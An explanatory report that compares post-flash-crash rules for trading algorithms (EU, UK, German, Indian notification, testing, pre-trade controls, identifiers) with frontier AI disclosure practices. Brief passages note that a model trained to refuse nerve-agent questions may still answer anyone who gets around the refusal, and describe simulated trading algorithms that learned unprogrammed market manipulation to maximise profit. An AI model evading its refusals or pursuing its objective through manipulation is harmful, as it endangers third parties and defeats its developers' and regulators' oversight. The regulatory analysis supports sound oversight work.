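# Lessons from algorithmic trading registration and testing rules for frontier AI disclosure

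## What are trading-algorithm rules and frontier AI disclosures, and why compare them?

Trading-algorithm rules are the laws and regulations for firms that use computer programs to place orders on financial markets. The main ones date from the years after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. To differing degrees, they require firms to tell a public authority that they trade this way, to test their programs and to keep records. Frontier AI disclosures are statements by developers of the most advanced AI models about what those models can do and what dangers turned up in testing. Some are voluntary, and others are made under recent laws.

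The people who understand an AI model best work for the company that profits from it, which makes it hard for governments to learn what the model can do. Financial supervisors faced this problem first, with trading algorithms. They can now learn from years of filings and failures, and from one large proposal that they abandoned, while AI regulators have much less experience to draw on so far.

### What a trading algorithm does

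If a fund wants to sell 50,000 shares in one company and offers them all at once, the price will probably drop before it has sold many. The fund can instead use a program that checks every minute how many shares changed hands in the previous minute and offers a tenth of that number. If 20,000 shares traded, the program offers 2,000, and at that pace it finishes in 25 minutes. The fund might also set a minimum price, such as $19.50.

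Traders call the fund's original instruction the parent order and the small pieces child orders. Mutual funds and pension funds commonly use programs that split orders this way, according to *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation paper from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

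A person chose the company, the total and the rule, but the program sets the timing and size of each child order, which is enough to make it a trading algorithm in law. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a program automatically sets features such as whether to place an order, when, at what price and for how much, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to an exchange or process trades afterwards.

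A trade can involve "little or no human intervention" even if a trader clicks to approve the order, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors. If a program chose the price or the quantity, the trade is algorithmic regardless of who approved it. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not make the trade algorithmic, provided that a person also handles the execution. ESMA notes that, on this reading, professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

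A strategy is decision logic that pursues a defined trading aim, such as market making (standing ready both to buy and to sell). It differs from an algorithm, and several algorithms may carry out one strategy together.

### Who handles an order

The trading firm owns or hires the algorithm and runs it with its own money or a client's. A broker gives the firm access to the exchange. In futures markets the broker is often also the clearing firm, which guarantees the trades, so it can lose money if the trading firm sends reckless orders. The exchange runs the computers that match buyers with sellers. The supervisor, a public authority such as the CFTC, the FCA or a national authority in the EU, does not handle the orders and mostly sees records of past activity.

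Any of the first three can run a pre-trade control, an automatic check that can stop an order before it reaches the market. In the example, the fund's own system might block any child order above 10,000 shares, the broker might cap the fund's total exposure, and the exchange might reject a price far from the last trade. Some firms have direct market access, so their orders reach the exchange without passing through the clearing firm's systems.

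Firms that compete on speed have a reason to keep these checks to a minimum, because each one takes time. The CFTC reported that round-trip time on one exchange group's platform had fallen from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 in 2011. It feared a race to the bottom in which firms cut back controls to save fractions of a second, a worry some market participants had already raised. According to the CFTC's proposed rules, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), algorithmic systems were on at least one side of over 60 percent of US futures volume in roughly the two years to October 2014.

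### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US markets were nervous about European government debt, and the main share indices were more than 4 percent below the previous day's close. They then fell a further 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and rebounded almost as fast.

The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, published a joint report that September. According to the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the trouble began at 2:32 pm, when a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm, much like the one described above, was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, with no price floor or time limit.

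High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first batches and soon began trading the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program sped up even though few new buyers meant to keep what they bought. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same fund group had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts using several algorithms and some manual trading.

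At 2:45 the futures exchange's safeguard halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and futures prices steadied. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, where many firms had switched off their systems to work out what was happening. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

The main finding was that automatically executing one large order in a stressed market can trigger extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm ignores price. The selling program followed its rule, and the damage came from how it interacted with other traders' algorithms. In 2015 US authorities also alleged that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders with no intention of trading on them.

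One of the first remedies, which the SEC approved within weeks, was a five-minute trading pause for any large company's stock whose price moved 10 percent in five minutes. Rules about the algorithms themselves took longer. The EU wrote duties to notify, test and document into MiFID II, its law on financial markets, and RTS 6, a detailed regulation under that law. Both have applied since January 2018. In the United States, the CFTC consulted in 2013, proposed Regulation Automated Trading in 2015 and withdrew it in 2020.

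### Notifying, registering and approving

People use "registering algorithms" loosely for several duties that differ greatly in the work they require of a firm and the information they give a supervisor.

Under a duty to notify, the firm tells its supervisor that it engages in algorithmic trading, and one message covers all 200 of its algorithms. Article 17 of MiFID II imposes this kind of duty. The firm notifies its home authority and the authority of the exchange where it trades. Neither authority assesses any algorithm at that point. The supervisor learns whom to question, and the same article lets it demand descriptions of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and details of its testing.

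Registration puts a firm or person on an official list and gives them continuing duties. The old trading pits worked on a similar idea, with exchanges granting trading privileges to individual brokers and traders. When trading moved to computers, a gap opened. The CFTC pointed out in 2015 that many firms trading large volumes with their own money, including high-frequency traders, had never registered with it. Its proposal would have required some of them to register, but the register would have listed traders rather than individual algorithms. The licence introduced by Germany's 2013 high-frequency trading law also applies to the firm.

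Registering each algorithm would require 200 entries, plus another whenever the firm added one. Someone must first define what counts as one algorithm, which is difficult. ESMA warns of the same difficulty with strategies, because without a common definition one firm may group many instruments and exchanges into a single strategy while another claims to have thousands. An entry on such a list records that the algorithm exists and who runs it, but not necessarily that anyone has examined it.

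Approval before use goes much further. The authority examines each algorithm, and the firm can't use it until the authority approves, just as a drug company needs permission to sell a medicine. Our imaginary firm would face 200 reviews, and presumably another after each material change, meaning one large enough to require new testing. Article 17 doesn't require this approval. The firm tests its algorithms and its own staff decide when to release them. ESMA asks only that firms document these "internal authorisations" well enough for a supervisor to check.

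### Frontier models and their capabilities

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Developers train a very large neural network on text, images and computer code, then refine it with feedback and practice tasks. Its abilities come from this training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as the one-tenth rule in the selling program, so developers largely find out what it can do by trying it.

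A capability is something a model can do when a competent person tries to get it to, such as translating a contract or finding a security flaw in software. This can differ from what the model usually does. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may still know the answers and give them to anyone who gets around the refusal.

Capability is also hard to measure. Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and usually focus on dangerous abilities, but the results depend on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a task after a one-line request may manage it with better instructions, access to tools and ten attempts. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but the tester may have given up too early on a model that fails.

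Governments want to know the test results because a model that can find security flaws helps people who attack software as well as people who repair it. Attacks harm people who never dealt with the developer. The developer normally learns of the ability first, and if it tells the authorities early, they can warn the operators of vulnerable systems or press for stronger safeguards before release. Disclosure also lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its promises. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards for one model. Laws in the EU and some US states now require some of this disclosure. A system card is closer to a notification than an approval, because publishing one does not mean that any authority has cleared the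 model.

### Grounds for the comparison, and for doubting it

In both fields, private firms run software that changes quickly and that outsiders cannot inspect. Trading firms guard their code as a business secret and adjust it constantly. ESMA cautions that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. AI developers likewise keep the details of their training private and update their models often.

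In both fields, the regulator also depends on the firm's own tests. When a European supervisor uses Article 17 to ask for details of testing, it receives the firm's account of tests that the firm designed and ran. In a statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Heath Tarbert, then the agency's chairman, acknowledged that exchanges understand the risks they face better than the regulator does. He took this as a reason to give exchanges latitude, but it could equally be a reason to demand more information from them.

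Newer trading algorithms, like general AI models, can acquire behaviour that their makers never specified. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained algorithms solely to make a profit in a simulated market. Each algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on the average price in that market. Under two separate training methods, the algorithms learned to trade heavily at a loss to shift the average, and earned more on the contract than they lost. No one had programmed this strategy, which would probably be illegal manipulation if a person used it on purpose. The other traders in the simulation gained as a group, so they had little reason to complain. The simulation provides little evidence of how often this happens on real exchanges.

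The main reason to doubt the comparison is that trading algorithms act through an exchange. Whatever its inner workings, an algorithm acts by sending orders in a standard form, each with a price, a quantity and a time. The exchange keeps records and can refuse an order, halt trading for five seconds or cancel trades the same evening. Rauterberg relies on this when he predicts that regulators will find it far simpler to shape behaviour in trading than in online speech, since exchanges and brokers already act as gatekeepers.

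A general model has no such venue. People can use it for almost anything, from homework to an attack on a hospital's computers, and its output may do harm months later in a place unknown to the developer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has some control over access, because it can log requests and block users. But once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

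## What must European and British trading firms notify, test and document?

A firm in the EU or the UK that trades by algorithm tells its supervisor very little unless the supervisor asks. Most of its duties concern work it must do and document internally. Article 17 of MiFID II sets the basic rule, and RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*) gives the detail. The UK has its own versions of both.

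Suppose an Amsterdam firm with 200 algorithms builds one more, a market maker for the shares of a French company that trade in Paris at about €20. The program offers to buy 500 shares at €19.98 and to sell 500 at €20.02, moves both prices as the market moves, and earns four cents on every share it both buys and sells. When it has bought many more shares than it has sold, a second routine sells the surplus in small pieces.

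### What reaches the supervisor

The firm notified the Dutch and French authorities when it began algorithmic trading in Paris. That notification also covers algorithm number 201, the market maker, so both authorities may remain unaware that this algorithm exists. Article 17 does not prescribe a form for the notification. The FIA, a futures industry trade association, keeps an overview of the procedures of 17 national authorities.

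The Dutch authority, as the firm's home supervisor, can demand details of its strategies, limits, controls and tests. The French authority can get these details by asking the Dutch one, which must pass them on. If the firm counts as a high-frequency trader, it must also store a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones, and hand it over on request.

Article 17 allows the home authority to make its demands "on a regular or ad-hoc basis", so it could turn an occasional request into a yearly filing without a change in the law.

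Firms must report some events to their supervisor without being asked. RTS 6 requires prompt notice of any material breach of a firm's physical or electronic security, with an incident report on what happened and how the firm will prevent a repeat. Market abuse law separately requires firms to report orders that look like manipulation. These reports cover problems that have already occurred, not how an algorithm works.

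The firm keeps its test plans and results, change log and yearly validation report in-house. Article 17 requires records good enough for the supervisor to check compliance, so the supervisor can obtain nearly all of this material, but it has to know what to ask for.

### Owners and tests before the first order

RTS 6 requires firms to have clear lines of accountability and procedures for approving the development, release and updating of algorithms. Firms must also separate their trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can hide unauthorised trades. Compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but do not have to read code. They also need continuous contact with colleagues who know the detail, and access to whoever can trigger the emergency stop. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders.

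The firm then runs a conformance test by connecting the market-making program to the exchange's systems. The test checks that the exchange's matching system handles the program's orders as intended and that the program correctly reads new prices from the exchange. The firm repeats the test before every material update of the algorithm and whenever the exchange materially changes its own systems. The test does not check whether the program's trades are sensible, so a program that bought every share on offer at any price could pass.

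Behavioural testing checks the algorithm's trading decisions, although RTS 6 does not use that name. The firm must have methods to ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working under market stress, and lets staff switch it off if necessary. A falling price is dangerous for a market maker because a program that keeps offering to buy will accumulate shares as the price drops. The firm might test for this by replaying a day on which the share lost 8 percent in ten minutes and checking how many shares the program ends up holding.

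These tests must run in an environment separate from live trading. The firm can build its own or use one from an exchange or software vendor, but it stays responsible for the testing either way. RTS 6 lists no scenarios and sets no pass mark for this stage. The European Commission exempted only programs that choose investments for people to trade by hand.

A person designated by senior management then authorises the release. The market maker needs no other approval, since no supervisor has to clear the release.

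Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also limit how many instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the position it may build up, and how many exchanges it uses. The market maker might start with quotes of 100 shares on the Paris exchange alone and a maximum holding of 2,000 shares, while staff watch the algorithm more closely than usual. The same precautions apply when an algorithm with years of success elsewhere enters a new market. Some firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) began with small pilot trades.

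### Five limits on each order

Once the market maker is running at full size, every order must pass the firm's pre-trade controls. RTS 6 requires five kinds of control and lets the firm choose the figures. The settings below are invented.

| Pre-trade control | What it stops | Setting for the market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders priced too far from the market | 5 percent above or below the last trade |
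| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much money | €25,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | 1,000 shares |
| Maximum message limit | Too many new orders, changes and cancellations | 100 messages a second |
| Repeated execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | 400 repetitions |

Value and volume need separate limits because share prices differ so much. An order for 1,000 shares costs €20,000 at the French company's price, but €900,000 if someone mistakenly sets the program to trade a €900 share. The price collar must apply both to each order and over a period, so that a series of orders cannot move the price too far in small steps. When the throttle reaches its limit, it disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

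The firm can't rely solely on the exchange's own filters. According to ESMA, the controls cover every order, whatever its size, and a market maker's quotes, since another trader can accept a quote the moment it appears. A firm may omit a control that doesn't fit the strategy, or whose aim another control already achieves, but it must justify the omission in its yearly self-assessment.

ESMA also expects firms to set the limits using quantitative data, document their reasoning, and count how often each limit triggers. The count helps a firm spot badly set limits, such as one that never triggers in a year and may be too loose to stop anything, or one that triggers every hour and that staff learn to treat as a nuisance.

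### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA calls a limit a hard block if it stops the order and the trader cannot override it. A limit that the trading desk can release by itself is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Firms must have hard blocks for all five controls. Traders must not be able to change the setting or split a blocked order into pieces that fit under the limit. Risk management and compliance staff should be involved in any change to the setting, and firms should write the limit into the algorithm's code where possible.

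A soft block is a warning set below the hard limit, which the trader can override. A firm with a hard cap of 1,000 shares might set a soft one at 800, so an order for 900 shares would alert the trader and the staff who monitor trading. ESMA recommends that overriding the warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order, because a person can dismiss a pop-up without reading it. Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them.

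RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that a hard block has stopped, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the case and a designated individual must authorise it.

### A fault that passes all five controls

One afternoon the market maker has bought 50,000 more shares than it has sold. The selling routine takes over, splits the surplus into 100 orders of 500 shares and sends one order a second. This should sell the surplus in under two minutes.

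A fault now stops the routine from recording its own sales, so its count of shares left to sell never falls and it keeps sending slices. After five minutes it has sent 300 slices, totalling 150,000 shares. The firm has sold 100,000 shares it did not own and must buy them back at whatever price it can get.

The routine triggered none of the five controls. Each slice was half the 1,000-share cap and worth about €10,000, well below the value limit. The routine sent one message a second, against a limit of a hundred. Its selling pushed the price down by 2 percent, which is inside the collar, and it repeated 300 times, below the limit of 400.

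A firm can catch this fault by comparing a running total of the slices with the size of the parent order. If the parent order is to sell 50,000 shares, the hundredth slice brings the total to exactly 50,000, and the check blocks the next one. A cap of 60,000 shares on parent orders would not catch the fault, because the original instruction was correct and within the cap.

According to ESMA's briefing, supervisors expect firms to apply volume and value limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check the cumulative total to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

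RTS 6 requires firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. If a running total counted confirmed sales instead, and took its confirmations from the same broken feed as the selling routine, it would fail along with the routine. RTS 6 also requires, where appropriate, a limit on the whole desk's position. This limit works as a running total too, but a desk allowed to hold 300,000 shares would not reach it in this example.

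### Monitoring and the kill function

While the firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must monitor its trading in real time. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. It also does not accept the IT department in this role, because IT lacks the power and the tools to challenge a trader. The supervisor and the exchange must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

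RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to generate an alert within five seconds of an event. In the example, the faulty routine sends another 2,500 shares in that time. If a person then needs two minutes to understand the alert and act on it, the routine sends another 60,000. Monitoring limits the damage from such a fault, but only an automatic check can prevent it.

The person who acts can use the kill function, which RTS 6 defines as the ability to cancel immediately any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, or it could not cancel selectively. The kill function cannot undo completed trades. The selling routine's slices sell almost at once, so there would be little left to cancel, and the firm would still have to buy back 100,000 shares.

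RTS 6's business continuity rules require a firm to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing any remaining positions without creating disorder in the market. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year.

A firm that pursues a market-making strategy must sign an agreement with the exchange to keep quoting for a set share of the trading day. Article 17 lifts this obligation in exceptional circumstances, which can include trouble with the firm's own systems. Without that exception, a firm that met its duty to withdraw a faulty algorithm might breach its duty to keep quoting.

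### After a change

Once the market maker is live, RTS 6 requires new testing after a substantial change and a review by a designated person before any material change. The firm must also record when the material change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. These rules depend on telling large changes from small ones, but RTS 6 does not define "material".

ESMA filled the gap in its non-binding 2026 briefing, which treats any modification as material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. A change to how the Amsterdam firm's market maker calculates its prices is therefore material. So is running the same code on a second exchange, loosening the 1,000-share cap or switching to another supplier of market data, even though the program's logic stays the same. ESMA also lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes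 after which firms should consider retesting.

The definition is broad, because almost any edit "may" alter behaviour, but firms still have to judge each case themselves. They have an incentive to classify changes as minor, since those changes reach the market sooner.

### The yearly self-assessment

Each year the firm reviews its algorithms, strategies and trading systems, its governance, its continuity arrangements and its overall compliance with Article 17. The risk management function writes a validation report on the results, with help from technical staff. If the firm has an internal audit function, that function audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then remedy any deficiencies. ESMA wants the self-assessment to state, for each article of RTS 6, whether the firm considers itself compliant, and to give a clear rationale for the overall conclusion.

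The review includes a stress test for which RTS 6 does set a figure. The firm checks that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it handled in the previous six months. ESMA admits that the volume test is harder to run, because it covers the whole cycle from generating orders to processing trades, and it accepts a reasonable level of assurance.

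This capacity test can show that the firm's computers will keep working on a very busy day, but not that the market maker will quote sensible prices. The test load is based on the firm's own activity over the previous six months, so a quiet half-year makes the test easier.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions artificial intelligence, but ESMA says national supervisors should look at how firms account for their use of AI in the self-assessment. Because compliance staff must understand the algorithms, ESMA also concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of such uses is reviewed every year.

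The firm keeps the finished report and submits it only if a supervisor asks for it. A later section covers what supervisors found when they asked.

### Algorithms from vendors and orders from clients

Many firms buy or rent their algorithms. If the Amsterdam firm had licensed its market-making algorithm from a software company, it would have the same duties. RTS 6 makes the firm fully responsible for software it procures or outsources, and requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. The vendor has no duties under RTS 6 unless it is itself an investment firm.

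A trading firm that buys an algorithm may be unable to see inside it. ESMA therefore says the contract should give the firm access to data, test documents and records, and an unconditional right to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. Where the firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself, the vendor can commit to meeting it. The firm should still help to set the pre-trade limits, so that they reflect the losses it is willing to risk. If the vendor breaks its commitment, any supervisory case is against the firm, which has to pursue the vendor itself. This gives supervisors someone to hold responsible, but it depends on the firm having the bargaining power to get such a contract.

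When one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. If both firms are engaged in it, both must comply. If the algorithm comes from a company outside the EU that has no EU authorisation, only the EU firm is responsible.

Under direct electronic access, a client sends orders to an exchange using a member firm's trading code, so the exchange records the orders under that code. Article 17 prohibits this access unless the member has effective controls, and makes the member responsible for its clients' compliance. The member must notify its supervisor that it offers such access, and RTS 6 applies to the member even if it runs no algorithms itself.

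Before granting access, the member examines the client's ownership, intended strategies, controls, past trading and, where available, disciplinary record. It reassesses the client's systems every year. All the client's orders must pass through pre-trade controls that are separate from the client's own and that only the member may set or change. If the selling routine with the faulty count belonged to a client, the member's running total could still stop it. The member's limits must be just as strict for "sponsored access", in which the client's orders go to the exchange without passing through the member's systems.

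A client that is itself an authorised investment firm is also directly responsible and answers to its own supervisor. If the client falls outside MiFID II, the member alone is responsible. Clients may also pass their access on to their own clients. The member must then be able to tell the different streams of orders apart, but it need not know who is behind them.

### Extra expectations for UK banks

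Banks in the UK also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. Its supervisory statement SS5/18 (PRA, 2018) sets out what it expects of banks that trade by algorithm. The statement covers all their algorithmic trading, including in markets outside the usual rules, such as ordinary currency trading.

SS5/18 is more specific than RTS 6 about who is responsible for algorithms. Each algorithm must have assigned owners who are accountable for its use and performance. The bank must also identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and record the duty in that person's statement of responsibilities. Before approval, every relevant function, such as the trading desk and risk management, must sign off on the risks that concern it, under both normal and "severe but plausible" conditions.

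The PRA also expects banks to have code tested by a competent team that had no part in writing it. RTS 6 does not require this for tests before release. The test records should note any material differences between the test and live environments. A regional variant of an algorithm counts as a new algorithm and needs its own testing and approval. Banks should not split a significant change into several small ones that each receive a lighter review.

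Every bank must keep a single inventory of its algorithms. Each entry gives a short description of the algorithm, its owners, the date and scope of its approval, any restrictions and a unique identifier. A second inventory lists the risk controls, their current settings and the people who may change each one. Staff who did not develop the algorithms review both inventories at least once a year, and the PRA can see them on request.

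SS5/18 leaves each bank to define "algorithm" in its own policy, so two banks with identical programs could report different numbers of algorithms in their inventories. ESMA has since given EU supervisors a common definition, partly out of concern that firms would otherwise under-report their systems.

The PRA's kill-switch requirement also goes further than the one in RTS 6. The controls must stop trading or cut off users' access, and a person must intervene before trading can restart. In the example, such a switch would have halted the selling routine itself.

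### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent reforms have mostly concerned exchanges and market data. In the EU, ESMA's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025) revised the organisational rules for trading venues and added provisions on circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price moves. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a package that would move the rules for exchanges from MiFID II into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Governments were still divided over parts of the package in early 2026. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) lists six trading topics for them to discuss, including the supervision of large exchanges and the minimum steps by which prices may move, but none concerns how firms test or document their algorithms.

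The main new EU text for trading firms is ESMA's February 2026 briefing. It reinterprets existing duties and is not binding, although national supervisors may well judge firms by it.

The FCA's 2025 review likewise created no new requirements and assessed UK firms against the existing RTS 6. SS5/18 is still dated June 2018. In 2026 the FCA proposed moving the UK's rules for trading venues into its own handbook and revoking all of RTS 8, the detailed regulation on market-making agreements. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, does not list RTS 6 among the texts affected. If the FCA goes ahead, a London market maker would lose the detailed rules about its agreement with the exchange but would still have to test and document its algorithms under RTS 6.

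## What happens when each algorithm must carry its own identifier?

The Amsterdam firm notifies the French and Dutch authorities that it trades by algorithm. If the firm sends a burst of strange orders, the authorities can't use that notification to work out which of its 201 programs sent them, but they can use an algorithm identifier, because each order carries the code. German exchanges made such codes compulsory in 2014, and the EU followed in 2018. India now registers individual algorithms that small investors use, while China collects reports on the accounts through which programs trade.

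### Germany's flagging rule

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect on 15 May 2013, required high-frequency firms to be licensed and changed the law on exchanges. Exchange rulebooks had to require members to mark orders generated by algorithms and identify the algorithm behind each one (BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act*, 2014). The Frankfurt Stock Exchange (2013) made this binding on its members from 1 April 2014.

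Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide for members of the German derivatives exchange, explains why algorithms needed identifiers. When people traded by hand, one trader was directly responsible for an order. Automated trading spread knowledge of a strategy across a firm's staff. Firms were reluctant to explain their strategies even to regulators, and nobody outside could reconstruct why a program had acted as it did.

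The guide follows guidelines from the state of Hesse, whose exchange supervisor oversees Eurex and the Frankfurt exchange. These guidelines treat a program as a trading algorithm if it sets at least one of seven features of an order without human involvement: the instrument, whether to buy or sell, the size, the order type, the price limit, the exchange, and the moment of sending. The identifier must represent the whole chain of instructions that produced the order, which the guide calls the decision path.

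Suppose a firm has five routines that can pass orders to one another. An order that runs through routines 1, 2 and 3 needs a different identifier from one that runs through 1, 3 and 4. Five routines allow 325 paths if the sequence matters and no routine runs twice. The firm can number them all in advance or have its system issue a new number whenever a new path occurs.

A change to the instructions also requires a new identifier if it makes the algorithm behave differently. For example, Eurex treats a program as two algorithms if it bases its quotes on home-market prices while that market is open and on futures prices when it is closed. Buying the same data from another vendor doesn't change the identifier, but the firm may still have to retest the algorithm under ESMA's advice.

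The number must also appear on every change and cancellation, as the FIA (2019) notes. This matters for spoofing, which works through cancelled orders.

The state supervisor can demand a description of a firm's strategies, parameters and limits at any time, and can prohibit a strategy. An exchange's disciplinary committee can fine a member up to €250,000 or ban it for up to 30 trading days for breaking rules that protect orderly trading. The flagging rule stayed in force after MiFID II took effect. The Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs (2018), which supervises the Munich exchange, reminded members of the rule that December, and added that using an algorithm without first testing it for disruptive effects can be an offence.

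### Codes in European trade reports and order records

MiFID II extended the idea to the whole EU on 3 January 2018, and the codes now appear in two sets of records. After a trade, the investment firm sends a transaction report to its national authority. The exchange separately keeps details of every order, including those that never traded, and must make them available to its own authority.

Both records have one field for the decision to buy or sell and another for the decision on how to carry it out. If a fund manager decides to sell 50,000 shares and a program splits the sale into smaller orders, the investment field holds the manager's code and the execution field holds the program's. For the Amsterdam market maker, both fields hold the algorithm's code. Eurex's *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements* also lists a marker that shows whether each code belongs to a person or a program.

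The firm chooses each algorithm's identifier. Under the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the British version of the rule, each set of code or trading strategy must have a unique identifier, whatever it trades and wherever it trades. The firm must use the identifier consistently and can never reassign it to another program. The European Commission's *RTS 22* (2016), the regulation on transaction reports, justifies the requirement on the ground that a program that makes investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse.

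Germany's rule identifies an algorithm by the path an order took, whereas the European rule identifies it by the code or the strategy. One program with 325 paths could therefore have 325 German identifiers and a single European one. Seyfert, a sociologist, argues that the two laws help to create the algorithms they regulate, in very different ways.

These rules remain in force in 2026. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) left both reporting regulations unchanged pending a wider review. According to the law firm Linklaters, that review ended in July 2026 with proposals that include discouraging national authorities from enforcing certain fields in transaction reports. The proposal concerns the rules on transaction reports and instrument data, so the codes in the exchanges' order records would stay.

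### From a burst of orders to one program

Suppose 4,000 orders to buy the French share reach the Paris exchange within two seconds, and nearly all of them are cancelled before anyone can trade against them. The price rises from €20.00 to €20.05, and someone sells 30,000 shares at the higher price. The French authority suspects spoofing and starts tracing the orders back to their source.

1. It obtains the exchange's order records for those two seconds. Transaction reports would not show the burst, because they cover only completed trades.
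2. It sorts the orders by member firm and then by algorithm code. Of the 4,000 orders, 3,900 came from the Amsterdam firm under code 7031.
3. It searches for 7031 on other days and in other shares. Because the firm must use one code everywhere, a repeated pattern stands out. Transaction reports also show that the same firm sold the 30,000 shares, but under code 7044.
4. It asks the Dutch authority, as the firm's home supervisor, to obtain descriptions of both programs, their change logs and the names of the people responsible.
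5. It checks the firm's explanation against the records. Perhaps 7031 had a fault, or perhaps the firm designed the two programs to work together.

The identifiers let investigators find the right programs within the first three steps, before the firm knows about the inquiry. They do not show intent, which investigators must establish from the code, the logs and the staff.

The trail is weaker when a client trades through a member's access. If the client made both the investment and execution decisions, the member leaves the investment field empty and enters a standard code in the execution field to show that nobody in the firm decided. The record then identifies only the client, so the authority must ask the client which program it used. German rules have a similar gap. A broker that forwards a client's order passes on the client's identifier, but if the broker's own program changes even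 one of the seven features, only the broker's identifier has to reach the exchange.

### Exchanges that keep a register

A code such as 7031 means little until someone links it to an owner. Eurex has its members register each code with the name of a responsible person, and its daily error reports list unregistered codes that appear on orders.

Eurex's *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026), a circular to members, announced a fuller register, planned to start on 9 November 2026. For each new algorithm or substantial update, the member must confirm that it has tested the program and state whether it used the exchange's test environment, its own or a third party's. From early 2027, Eurex will also ask members each year for documents on how they test. Algorithms already on the register need no test entry until their next substantial update, so the register will be incomplete for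 some time.

The confirmation is a two-letter entry in a file that the member uploads. It records the member's statement that it tested the algorithm, and Eurex can examine only the yearly documents. The Tradegate Berlin Stock Exchange's *Test und Registrierung von Handelsalgorithmen zur Verwendung im elektronischen Handelssystem TRADEGATE* goes further by requiring members, since 1 January 2026, to test an algorithm in the exchange's own environment before its first use on the exchange.

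### India's registration of retail algorithms

India's rules concern small investors who trade through an API, which lets a customer's program send orders directly to a broker. Many rent these programs from specialist vendors. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, brought the vendors and their programs under supervision through the brokers and exchanges.

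In India, every algorithmic order sent through an API must carry an identifier that the exchange provides, according to Tax Management India's *New SEBI Framework Requires Exchange Registration and Two-Factor Authentication* (2025). Vendors must join an exchange's approved list and act as agents of the broker, which must secure the API and handle investors' complaints. Exchanges register the algorithms and supervise the trading, so they know about an algorithm before it trades, whereas a European authority may first see an algorithm's identifying code during an investigation.

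Investors who write their own programs must register them only above ten orders a second, a threshold the exchanges set. A hobbyist whose program places two orders a day does not need to register it.

SEBI's rules depend on whether the user can know a program's logic. The logic of a "white box" algorithm is disclosed and the user could reproduce it, as with a program that sells a tenth of the market's volume each minute. With a "black box" algorithm, the user sees only the trades. The vendor of a black box must register with SEBI as a research analyst, the category for people who publish investment recommendations, and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the vendor must register the algorithm again.

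This puts the heavier duty where customers are least able to judge the product. It also makes frequent changes burdensome. The scheme works poorly for programs that keep adjusting their own rules, because nobody can easily say when their logic has changed.

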